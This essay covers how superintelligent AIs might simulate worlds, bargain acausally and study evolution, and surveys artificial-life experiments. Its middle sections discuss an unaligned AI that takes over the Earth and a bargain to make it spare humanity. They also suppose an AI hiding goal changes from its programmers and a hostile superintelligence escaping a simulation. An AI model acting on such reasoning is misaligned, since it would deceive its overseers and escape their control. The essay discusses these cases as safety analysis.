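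Now suppose that B will give if it predicts that A will give, and that its prediction is right with probability q. If A gives, it can expect 3q − 1. If it keeps its planet, it can expect 3(1 − q). Giving is better when

3q − 1 > 3(1 − q), or q > 2/3

B can therefore make quite a few mistakes without spoiling the trade. A's choice does not cause B's, but it is evidence of what B has predicted. Under evidential decision theory, such evidence matters to what A should do, just as it meant that Margaret should not run her program. Under causal decision theory, A should keep the planet, because nothing A does can change B's decision. The trade also requires A to care about forests it will never see.

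If two superintelligences, A and B, each try to predict the other by simulating it, A's simulation of B has to simulate A, which has to simulate B, and so on forever. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines a way around this, using an imagined device that shows two AIs a simulation of themselves facing the same choice. A single simulation does not help, because an AI that has seen it knows that it is real and can safely refuse to cooperate.

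The result changes if the simulated agents have such a device too, and every device has a 1% chance of failing to run. There are 99 nested simulations on average, and no agent can tell whether it is real. Suppose A and B both give unless they see an agent refuse to give in the simulations below them, and that they care only about what happens in reality. An agent that keeps its planet has a 1% chance of being real and saving 1 unit. It has a 99% chance of being simulated, in which case the agents above it see what it did and stop giving, and its real counterpart loses the 2 units that cooperation would have brought. Keeping the planet therefore brings an expected gain of 0.01 and an expected loss of 1.98. Kovarik and colleagues warn that one agent could use the same kind of threat to force an unfair deal on the other.

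A and B could not share a device if they had no contact. But each could run its own simulations, using a program that Oesterheld proposed in 2019. The program has a small chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other agent's program and does whatever that program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that this works for two agents but fails with three. Each program then has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that their simulations end together. But AIs in separate galaxies would have no obvious way to agree on a sequence.

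### Proofs instead of simulations

The main argument against bargaining by simulation is that proving what the other agent will do takes much less computation. Suppose A and B each give if they can find a proof that the other will. If there is a proof that both give, each will find it, so both will give. A and B can prove this conditional statement from each other's programs. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, any suitable system that can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true" can also prove X. So there is a proof that both give, and both agents find it and give. The proof is short, avoids the endless chain of simulations, and doesn't create simulated beings who could suffer.

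Some writers on acausal trade add that an AI could look for rules that nearly all other civilizations would accept, such as not entering another civilization's territory without permission, instead of bargaining with them one at a time. This would be more like moral philosophy than simulation.

Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network, whereas anyone who has the network can run it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. The programs analysed that code so badly that the top three places went to ones that ignored it and played at random.

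Language models are another alternative, because they can judge an agent without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it. Glass gave a language model written descriptions of nine strategies for sharing or taking money and asked it to decide how each would treat the others. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first, and always taking came last.

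Glass introduces the game with an encounter between two species in deep space, in which the more advanced one studies the other's culture before deciding how to treat it. But an AI cannot study aliens that are permanently out of reach, because it has no code to prove things about and no description to read. The argument from efficiency is convincing once the AI knows how the other agent makes decisions. Before that, the AI has to work out which agents probably exist, and it might do so by simulating their origins.

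### Simulating where superintelligences come from

In his 2012 talk *Why Now?*, Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, imagined superintelligences that want to communicate but find the speed of light too slow. They could create interactive copies of one another instead. If both copies were accurate, the conversation might be indistinguishable from a real one.

To find interesting partners, a superintelligence would simulate many possible minds. Many of these minds would share part of their history, so Tallinn proposed a tree search to avoid simulating that part repeatedly. The AI simulates history up to the creation of one superintelligence, goes back a step, changes something and runs forward again. Then it goes back two steps, and so on. If history had 30 stages and the AI tried two versions of each, it would simulate the first stage twice and the last about a billion times, which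 is about half of all the stages it would simulate.

Tallinn used this to explain why we seem to live so close to the arrival of superintelligence. But if the stages were only moments long, most people should find themselves in the final moments, not years earlier.

A tree search would save the most computation on evolution. If it simulated very simple neurons, the AI could replay human history about 20 billion times with the computation needed to evolve humans once. It would learn a great deal about the superintelligences that humans might build, but it would have to evolve other species separately.

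A superintelligent AI might need to simulate the species that build other superintelligences in more detail than the superintelligences themselves. An AI running on a planet-sized computer could not reproduce every operation of an equally large computer without falling behind. But if it knew another AI's goals and decision-making process, it might be able to predict a deal without copying the rest. Those goals could depend on which species built the other AI, what that species wanted and what mistakes it made. Working this out by simulation would mean simulating animals and people, who could suffer even if the superintelligence they built had no feelings.

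The number of histories the AI needs depends on how much superintelligences' goals vary. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom says that, for all we know, almost every failure to give an AI the intended goals might lead to the same goals. In that case, the AI could learn most of what it needed from a few histories. If the goals vary widely, it would need many more. By the 3/n rule, it would have to run three million histories without seeing a particular goal to rule out that more than one superintelligence in a million has it. But trading with superintelligences whose goals are that rare might not be worthwhile.

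Bostrom's "cosmic host" is whatever beings have the most influence over the universe, such as galactic civilizations, superintelligences or the people simulating us. He thinks they might cooperate by modelling one another's choices. One of them might even care how a particular human behaves, because another is modelling that human and will act on the result. Bostrom does not say these models have to be detailed, so a host could exist without simulating anyone conscious.

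### Simulating newly built AIs

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposed a bargain that humans might offer. If people build a superintelligence that shares their values and it acquires vast resources, they would simulate many societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and leaves the people there alone, the simulators would give it ten real planets.

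An AI that takes over the real world cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability that it is. Sparing the Earth costs it one planet if it is real and gains it ten if it is simulated, so it should spare the Earth if

10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11

To get the reward, the AI must commit itself to protecting humans before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is simulated.

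Matolcsi wants everyone in the simulations to end up glad to have been created. The simulated humans should preferably be unconscious or played by willing actors, and otherwise the simulators should give them a good afterlife. An actor can't replace the AI, so the simulators should treat it well even if it refuses the deal. Matolcsi is offering a reward and does not want to punish anyone. Creating suffering minds as a threat would be blackmail rather than an experiment.

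The AI researcher Nate Soares, whose earlier post Matolcsi was answering, doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer in the deal, which he thinks of as a trade between branches of quantum reality. If humans would have survived only if 75 coin tosses had all come up heads, they would survive in one branch out of about 4 × 10^22. Even if those survivors offered everything they had, Soares argues, they could hardly buy a single star for everyone else.

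Matolcsi replied that survival could not be that unlikely, since small accidents over a few years can change who leads a country or which research succeeds. Soares agreed that if you go back 50 years, fewer than 75 such accidents would very likely have been enough to save us. But survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many other lost worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours, and other AIs might outbid them.

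Another commenter noted that an AI that had conquered its world could run its own simulations, in which young AIs were free to harm humans. If it was more likely to win than humans were, it could run more simulations than they could. The commenter concluded that humanity could expect only a share of the universe about equal to its chance of winning. Others answered that even a hundred-millionth of the universe's resources might be enough to save the Earth.

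Soares also argued that the number of simulations did not matter. To an AI that maximizes its expected number of planets, a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth no more than one simulation with a reward of ten million. Matolcsi agreed that this was true for an ideal reasoner, but wanted many simulations in case the first powerful AI was more impressed by the number of copies. The trade might therefore need very few simulated societies, and the rest would serve only to persuade an AI that reasons less well.

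### Advice against modelling aliens

Arbital gives three reasons why an AI might start modeling distant civilizations in detail. It might suspect that there are hidden aliens near Earth, perhaps because the sky is so empty. It might wonder whether it is in a simulation and try to work out who is running it. Or it might care what its copies in alien simulations could achieve, and want to know how the simulators would respond to its decisions.

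Yudkowsky advises against letting an early AI think about aliens at all unless its builders are extremely confident that it is safe. One danger is mind crime, since the simulated aliens might be conscious. Another is that a hostile superintelligence could escape from the simulation. The AI might also decide that it is probably in a simulation and try to please whoever is running it. Or it might conclude that some distant AI will do something terrible unless it changes its own goals and hides this from its programmers.

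Arbital argues that people would lose little by keeping a limited AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, because no known task requires such thinking. But this restriction would be hard to enforce. An AI that wants to explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations will naturally think about aliens, so its designers would have to stop it from pursuing an ordinary scientific question.

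Christiano found the danger from a simulated hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He thought safety researchers should raise such strange-sounding worries only when they have much stronger arguments, because otherwise people will dismiss the real dangers too. His objection does not apply to mind crime, since simulated aliens could suffer without escaping or threatening anyone. But Yudkowsky's advice would not prevent that suffering if a superintelligence had escaped human control, because its builders could no longer decide what it thought about.

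## How much detail a simulated world needs

An AI could run any of these experiments at many levels of detail, and its choice affects how much computing power the experiment needs, how accurate the answer is and whether anyone inside could suffer. Suppose it wants to know what happens to a small town when the mill that employs most of the residents closes. The simulation covers 10,000 people and ten square kilometres of land, down to a depth of ten metres. The AI could simulate a year there atom by atom, with detailed brains in less detailed surroundings, or as a set of statistics.

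### One town at three levels of detail

The atomic town weighs about 200 million tonnes, nearly all of it soil and rock, and contains roughly 10^37 atoms. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance about 10^−15 seconds at a time. If each atom takes 1,000 operations per step, one simulated second takes 10^55 operations. A planetary computer would take ten trillion years to simulate the whole year, about 700 times the age of the universe.

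If the AI simulates only the brains in detail, Bostrom's estimates for a single brain imply 10^18 to 10^21 operations per simulated second for the whole town. Simulating the surroundings adds little, because a person's senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second. Even at 1,000 operations per bit, the surroundings would add only 0.1% to the lowest estimate.

The statistical town might consist of 1,000 numbers, such as how many people of each age have a job. If the AI updates each number once per simulated day, using 1,000 operations each time, the town takes a million operations per simulated day. Simulating a single Hodgkin-Huxley neuron for one second takes more operations than that.

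| Version of the town | Operations for one year | A question it suits | Could it contain minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom by atom | 3 × 10^62 | How a new chemical in the river damages people's livers | Yes, if a faithful simulation of a brain is conscious |
| Detailed brains, rough scenery | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^28 | Whether a rumour about the mill starts a riot | Yes, on the same condition |
| Statistics | 4 × 10^8 | How many families move away | Almost certainly not |

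The atomic town would also include the local animals, simulated as exactly as the people. If insects and nematodes were spread evenly over the Earth, the town would have about 200 billion insects and 20 trillion nematodes. With rough scenery, the AI would only have to simulate how a fly looks and sounds. The AI would have little use for the atomic version, since it could study the chemical in one simulated liver.

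Existing programs show how quickly the computing power needed rises with fidelity. *Simulation Inferences*, an essay on how small a world-simulating computer could be, compares emulators, which let one computer imitate another. An early emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, ran on a 25 MHz processor, but it was somewhat inaccurate and the games had to be modified. A much more accurate one needs 1,600 MHz. Simulating every transistor of *Pong*, a far simpler game from 1972, at full speed would take about 15,000 MHz.

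### Which shortcuts would spoil the experiment

Bostrom suggests several ways to save computation on simulated people's surroundings. A simulation can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, because people observe so little of either. It can fill in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* compares this to a video game that draws only what the player can see.

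Bostrom adds that if someone notices a mistake, the simulation's director could edit that person's brain, or rewind by a few seconds and replay events so that the mistake never appears.

Bostrom was asking how a simulation could take shortcuts without simulated people noticing anything odd. In an experiment, the shortcuts must also leave the result unchanged. Simulating the stars in compressed form is harmless in the mill town, because nobody's decision to leave depends on the structure of distant galaxies. Filling in detail on demand is harmless only if the detail fits what has already happened. If a resident examines the well water a week after her neighbours fell ill, the program has to show her the bacteria that made them ill.

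Editing memories would spoil the experiment. Suppose the resident notices that the water looks different every time and concludes that the mill's owners are poisoning it. If the director erases this belief, the director partly causes what she does next and everything her neighbours do in response. The result is no longer evidence about how such a town behaves, which is a small-scale version of Greene's relevance problem.

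Whether rewinding biases the experiment depends on what the AI changes. If it adds the missing bacteria and lets the resident look again, it only corrects an error. If it reruns the scene so that she never looks, it biases the result. Suppose a resident tests the water in 400 of 1,000 runs and warns the others, and only 10% of those towns have an epidemic. In the other 600 runs, nobody tests the water and 60% of the towns have an epidemic. The true rate is 40%, but the AI will get about 60% if it rewinds to prevent every test or discards the 400 runs with tests.

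Rewinding also doesn't undo any suffering. If the residents are conscious, they have already lived through the seconds that the director erases.

Bostrom also suggests simulating a few people fully and filling the rest of the world with "shadow-people", who are just detailed enough that the others notice nothing suspicious. He says it is unclear how much computation this would save. Shadow-people in an experiment would also have to meet a higher standard than Bostrom's, because their behavior could affect the results. For example, a shadow shopkeeper who chats convincingly but never goes bankrupt would fool the customers but ruin a study of how a mill's closure affects a town.

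### What physics rules out

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much energy it would take to simulate our world in full. The calculation combines two physical limits. By the holographic principle, the information a region can contain depends on its surface area, at about one bit for every square with sides of 1.6 × 10^−33 centimetres, the Planck length. Erasing a bit also releases a minimum amount of heat, so the energy needed to encode I bits is at least

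I × k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gives off heat. Vazza uses 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space.

Describing the visible universe down to the Planck length would take up to 3.5 × 10^124 bits, and encoding them would take about 3 × 10^30 times as much energy as the universe contains. The Earth alone would take about 10^75 bits. Encoding those would take roughly the energy released by converting all the mass of a cluster of several hundred thousand stars, and each step of the simulation would take about as much again.

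Vazza then tries a coarser Earth that is still consistent with what physicists have observed. Very energetic neutrinos pass right through the planet, so he requires the whole interior to have a resolution of about 10^−21 centimetres. This takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits, which the computer could encode with the energy that the Sun gives off in two minutes. But tracking the neutrinos requires more than 10^31 steps per simulated second. Even a black hole used as a computer would take between 1.3 million and 100 million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower figure as 14 million years, but his 4.2 × 10^13 seconds is 1.3 million.)

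These results assume that the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours and that the simulation is equally detailed everywhere. They depend most on the time step. If steps of 10^−20 seconds were short enough, Vazza's black hole would take between three minutes and three and a half hours to simulate one second. The figure of 10^75 bits is the most that any object with the Earth's mass and size could contain. *Simulation Inferences* cites an upper bound of 100 bits per atom, at which the Earth's atoms would require only about 10^52 bits.

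At 100 bits per atom, the atomic town needs 10^39 bits, far below the 10^47 bits that Vazza cites as realistic for a computer the size of Jupiter. The obstacle is speed, though physics may allow a fast enough computer. Bostrom cites theoretical limits of 10^31 bits and 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. At those limits, a 100,000-tonne computer could store the town and run it 5,000 times faster than real time, but nobody knows how to build one.

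Vazza's limits don't restrict a simulation that models brains in detail and their surroundings roughly. If the town had a neutrino detector, the program could draw the detector's readings from a table of how often detections occur, without tracking neutrinos through rock. To keep the residents' experiences consistent, the program needs only a record of what they have observed and rules for producing new observations that fit. Everything 10,000 people could sense in a year comes to at most 3 × 10^19 bits, a tiny fraction of the 10^51 bits in Vazza's coarse Earth. This is a reply to Vazza's objection that people who share a world must have experiences that agree, and that physical experiments would quickly force the simulator to model the whole planet in fine detail.

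The town's computers are a harder case, because the residents can check the computers' answers. But 10,000 home computers, each running at 10^12 operations per second, would add only 1% to the lowest estimate of the computation needed for the brains.

Vazza concedes that the limits do not apply to a simulation of a single brain. In a footnote, he also allows that the simulation's scientists might be unconscious characters who report scripted measurements. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. A companion post, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that Vazza refutes something Bostrom never needed. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025) adds that he never estimates the minimum computation needed to support experience. For suffering, that minimum is the relevant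 figure, and it could be far below the computation needed to simulate a planet.

### Simulations inside simulations

The residents could use their computers to simulate towns of their own. According to *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022), nobody can simulate their entire universe from within it, and the outermost computer has to supply the computing resources for every nested level.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) proves that a universe could in principle contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including itself. This requires that a computer can calculate how the universe evolves, and that the universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with memory that can always be extended.

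A computer that perfectly simulates the world it is in must finish later than the moment it simulates. Suppose that by noon, a computer in the town hall had completely described the town as it was at that moment. Its memory would have to contain a description of that same memory as well as the rest of the town, and the description would be too long to fit. The computer can finish after noon, though. In one of Wolpert's examples, it counts until the chosen moment and then works out what everything else was doing at that time. To predict its own world ahead of time, an AI would therefore have to leave something out of the simulation, starting with some of the detail about itself.

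Wolpert's proof refutes the idea that each nested simulation must be less powerful than the one that contains it. But he sets aside the question of whether our physics allows a computer that avoids this loss of power, and a real computer would have fixed resources. If each town used a tenth of its computing power to simulate a town inside it, the tenth town down would have a ten-billionth of the original town's computing power. Greene's worry about nested civilizations using up their simulators' resources therefore still applies to any computer that someone could build.

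### When nothing is faster than running the simulation

An AI can't skip the simulation and calculate the answer directly if the system is computationally irreducible. To find out what such a system will be doing after a million steps, the AI has to run a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that such systems are common in nature, and that this is why people find complex systems so hard to understand.

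In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that people rarely need every detail of a system. They used the simplest cellular automata to test whether large-scale behaviour can be easier to predict. Each automaton is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

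Coarse-graining replaces many small parts of a system with fewer, larger variables that follow simpler rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N and gave each block a single value. They then looked for a new rule for the blocks that satisfied

summary of (old rule run for N × t steps) = new rule run for t steps on (summary of the start)

You get the same result whether you run the detailed system and then summarize it, or summarize its starting state and then run the simpler system.

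Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If you group its cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1, so every patch of 1s shrinks steadily from its edges.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, and do not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that the chance of finding a coarse description approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

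The count of 240 overstates the result, because a coarse version can be almost as complicated as the original, or too simple to be useful. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 rules known to be irreducible. When Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of six, they could reduce the 64 possible block patterns only to 63. Its one predictable coarse version tracks the pattern 01010, which rule 110 never produces, so the forecast is always that the pattern will be gone after one step. Rule 146 has a more informative coarse version, but nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible.

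The same test applies to a town as to a row of cells. The AI can use statistics alone if any two detailed towns with the same statistics today will have the same statistics next year. It can then leave out details that have no later effect, and details that change individual lives but not the totals, such as which of two neighbours gets the last job at the bakery. The town fails the test if one resident's temper decides whether there is a riot. The AI could still use a statistical model that gives a riot a 30% chance, but it would have to get that figure from historical records or detailed runs.

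*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) extends Israeli and Goldenfeld's conclusion to all natural and social sciences with an empirical basis, but presents this as a belief, without proof. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that even for very simple systems, we often don't know whether a shortcut exists or how to look for one.

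### Whether a cheaper model removes the minds

Suppose the AI is predicting whether the town's baker will leave, which depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about her, such as whether she has savings. These facts can combine in about a million ways, and a crude predictor might simulate a baker for each combination. If each fact changes her chance of leaving independently of the others, the AI needs only twenty probabilities and a formula. Yudkowsky describes this kind of efficient predictor on Arbital.

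He thinks even a predictor like this might be conscious, because a mind almost certainly does not have to be simulated down to the neurons. A model could treat some parts of a person abstractly and compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious.

Suppose the baker will leave only if she expects her customers to leave, which she works out by imagining what each of them is thinking. The twenty-number formula no longer works, because the AI has to follow her reasoning. It can still treat her savings as a probability, but it may have to compute her train of thought step by step, perhaps a single time to cover thousands of combinations. That computation doesn't match any one exact version of the baker, but it might still have thoughts and worries like hers.

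Whether it really would have them depends on the stronger claim discussed earlier, that programs quite unlike a copied brain can be conscious.

A model that takes less computation can avoid creating minds if it is too coarse to be conscious but can still answer the AI's question. This would require consciousness to depend on fine detail that has little effect on what people do, such as the exact workings of their synapses. The behaviour the AI cares about would also have to follow from coarser facts, and the AI would need to learn the coarse rules without running too many minds. If it had no records to learn from, it might run 1,000 detailed towns for a year, creating ten million years of experience, and then use the results in any number of statistical towns.

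A less detailed simulation would still contain conscious minds if consciousness came from some abstract organization that any sufficiently accurate model of a person must share, such as keeping track of one's own beliefs and feelings. This matters most when the AI is trying to predict what particular people will conclude in a situation nobody has faced before. If human reasoning were computationally irreducible, the AI could not find out exactly what a person would think without doing as much computation as the person's own reasoning requires. But nobody has shown that it is, and the AI may need to predict only the person's decision, not every thought behind it.

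For predicting totals, such as how many families leave, the most useful level of detail is probably too coarse to contain minds. The AI could run at least 10^16 statistical towns with the computing power needed for one with detailed brains, so it would have a strong reason to use statistics wherever they worked. Saad similarly expects most large social simulations to have no conscious inhabitants, even in futures where simulated minds outnumber humans. For predictions about individuals, we don't know enough about consciousness or efficient models to say which level of detail is more likely.

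An outside observer might also have trouble telling whether a model contains anyone. Wolpert describes a simulation run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The inhabitants' lives would seem normal to them, but the simulation would look like noise to an observer without the key.

If compact models can be conscious, more efficient simulation could make the problem worse. An AI that found a way to simulate a person with a millionth of the computation could simulate a million times as many people on the same computer.

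## Evolving digital organisms in artificial-life worlds

For more than thirty years, researchers have evolved organisms inside computers that are far too simple to have brains. Each organism is a short program that copies itself, sometimes with errors. Programs that copy themselves faster or last longer leave more descendants, so natural selection acts on them much as it acts on bacteria. This work belongs to artificial life, a field that builds lifelike systems in software, machines or chemicals to study what all living things might have in common. Its worlds are tiny compared with the re-run of evolution that a superintelligence might attempt, but they show some of what can happen in such a re-run.

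### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, wrote a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The program finds its beginning and end, calculates its length from them, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there. The copy then gets its own share of processor time. Memory serves as living space and processor time as energy.

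The memory fills up at about 375 programs. From then on, the system keeps deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors. It also flips a random bit about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the first program's offspring contain a copying error.

One such error produced a parasite. A flipped bit turned the marker for the copying procedure into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring had no copying procedure. The offspring could still reproduce by using a neighbour's procedure, because Tierra lets programs run, but not overwrite, one another's code.

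Some hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. The survivors evolved into smaller programs that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions then got between these programs and captured their processors.

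Ray had designed none of these relationships, so an AI that wanted a gentler re-run of evolution could not get one just by leaving predators and parasites out of the starting population. Removing them later would also change the results. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite, 15 of the 20 remained after 35 million instructions.

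The longest runs executed up to 2.86 billion instructions. Programs stayed around 80 instructions long for most of the early period, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million executed instructions. In two communities, programs grew even longer, and both communities died out soon afterwards. Ray suggests that their genomes "melted" because he had left the mutation rate unchanged as the programs got longer. At that rate, a program of 1,000 instructions would average between 0.4 and one copying error per offspring, so many of its offspring would be defective.

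In one run where Ray gave larger programs more processor time, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Tierra could therefore hold long programs, but because the run rewarded length itself, their growth is not evidence that they could do anything new.

### Avida and the value of intermediate steps

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a second such world, Avida, in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a way for programs to earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Researchers can therefore choose a task and see whether programs evolve the ability to do it.

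In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (*Nature*, 2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues chose a task called EQU, in which a program receives two 32-bit strings and must output a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation available is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus other instructions to move the numbers around.

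Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, all descended from an ancestor of 50 instructions that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The researchers rewarded nine such functions with extra processor time. The easiest doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. After nearly 16,000 generations, 23 of the populations had evolved EQU.

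Lenski and colleagues then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, although these populations produced nearly twice as many different programs. By the 3/n rule, the chance of success in that world was probably below 6%, compared with 46% in the first. No particular simpler function was essential. When they withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

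Lenski and colleagues answer the possible objection that the experiment was rigged by saying that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. This is a good answer to whether complex features can evolve at all, but it does not help an AI estimate how often they evolve in nature, where nobody sets the rewards. The AI would have to work out how much a slightly better eye or a slightly larger brain was worth to each animal. If it got these values wrong, its estimate could be off by as much as the difference between 46% and zero.

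The study also suggests that if an AI saved computation by running evolution in stages and carrying forward only the fittest organisms from each, it might discard the ancestors of the ones it was looking for. In one population, the mutation just before EQU appeared cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half, and only two programs had this version of the genome. Yet when Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first program that could do EQU, the ability disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the ability depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it appeared.

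Avida has also produced abilities that nobody was trying to evolve. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior in Digital Organisms* describes programs that evolved a way to count their own steps. This surprised the researchers, who had not set a problem that required measuring distance.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida team each started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Their main programming language has ten instructions, so most byte values do nothing. There is no fitness function. In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result and cuts it back in two. While running, a program can rewrite itself or its partner.

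In 40% of 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, only three of 1,000 had been taken over, so the random starting programs rarely included a successful replicator. Takeovers were just as common without random mutations. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

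Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that runs a program beside random noise for five generations and checks whether most of its bytes are still there. They could now tell when the first replicator appeared, even if it never spread. They compared interacting programs with randomly generated ones.

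| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. With this small adjustment, random generation needed about one-fiftieth as many programs as interaction did. This fits an older result: according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread. When Knierim and colleagues prevented programs from combining copied pieces into longer ones, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

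The choice of language also affects how easily replicators arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found none in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, and they suspect this length is a large part of the reason none arose, though not all of it. If a replicator needs one exact value at each position, every extra byte makes it 256 times rarer in random code, so three extra bytes make it about 17 million times rarer.

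An AI testing whether the Great Filter lies at the origin of life could get almost any answer, depending on which programming language it chose.

### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

Artificial-life researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex forms. *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), a doctoral thesis mainly about open-ended evolution, introduced a world related to Tierra that held several thousand self-copying programs. Ray counted 29,000 different self-copying programs in several days of running Tierra, but such a count includes every trivial variant.

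Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured complexity by what they call high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = (bits per byte, judging only by how often each value occurs) − (bits per byte after the best possible compression)

No computer can calculate the best possible compression in general, so the measure uses an ordinary compression program. Random bytes score about zero, because they need eight bits each and do not compress. If the whole population consists of copies of one program with 64 different byte values, the first term is six bits and the second is almost zero, so the score is about six. The measure is therefore good at detecting when one program has taken over. But the score would stay at about six even if the copies never changed again, so it cannot show that evolution is continuing.

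Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, measured novelty instead. A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data. They used one called CLIP, which turns pictures into lists of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. Their score for a simulated world is

the average, over all times t, of the greatest similarity between the picture at t and any earlier picture

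A low score means that the world keeps looking different from its past. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would give television static a low score too, because static never repeats exactly, even though it always looks the same to a person.

They scored all 262,144 rules in the family that includes the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The Game of Life ranked among the 5% most open-ended. They did not run this search on Lenia, a smoother relative, because early tests suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. In one Lenia world, the numbers from CLIP levelled off exactly when the picture seemed to stop changing.

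This is a better measure of what interests a human observer, but it depends on what shows up in a picture. If an organism evolved the ability to plan, its world might look no different. Some researchers argue that open-endedness is by definition impossible to measure. At least, no finite run can prove that novelty will continue forever.

Kumar and colleagues hope that better models and more computing power will let researchers search automatically for worlds that begin with simple cells and eventually become "an artificial alien civilization". They are curious about what forms of life are possible, but a superintelligence could run the same search to identify likely rivals.

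### Why these worlds level off

Copying errors limited Tierra's largest programs. In Avida, the limit was the number of functions the system rewarded, and the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely eventually performed all nine.

One possible remedy is to let organisms create problems for one another. In the Avida experiments in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, parasites infect a host by performing the same logic function that the host uses to gather resources, then take some of its processor time. Hosts may escape by changing their functions, and parasites may then evolve to perform the new functions.

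In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share memory and try to crash one another. The language model GPT-4.1 mini suggested changes to the code in place of random mutations. In each round, the system evolved a program to beat all the previous winners. Programs evolved against only one opponent beat or tied with about 28% of human-written programs on average. Over more rounds, the winners became more versatile, and one beat or tied with 84.5% of them.

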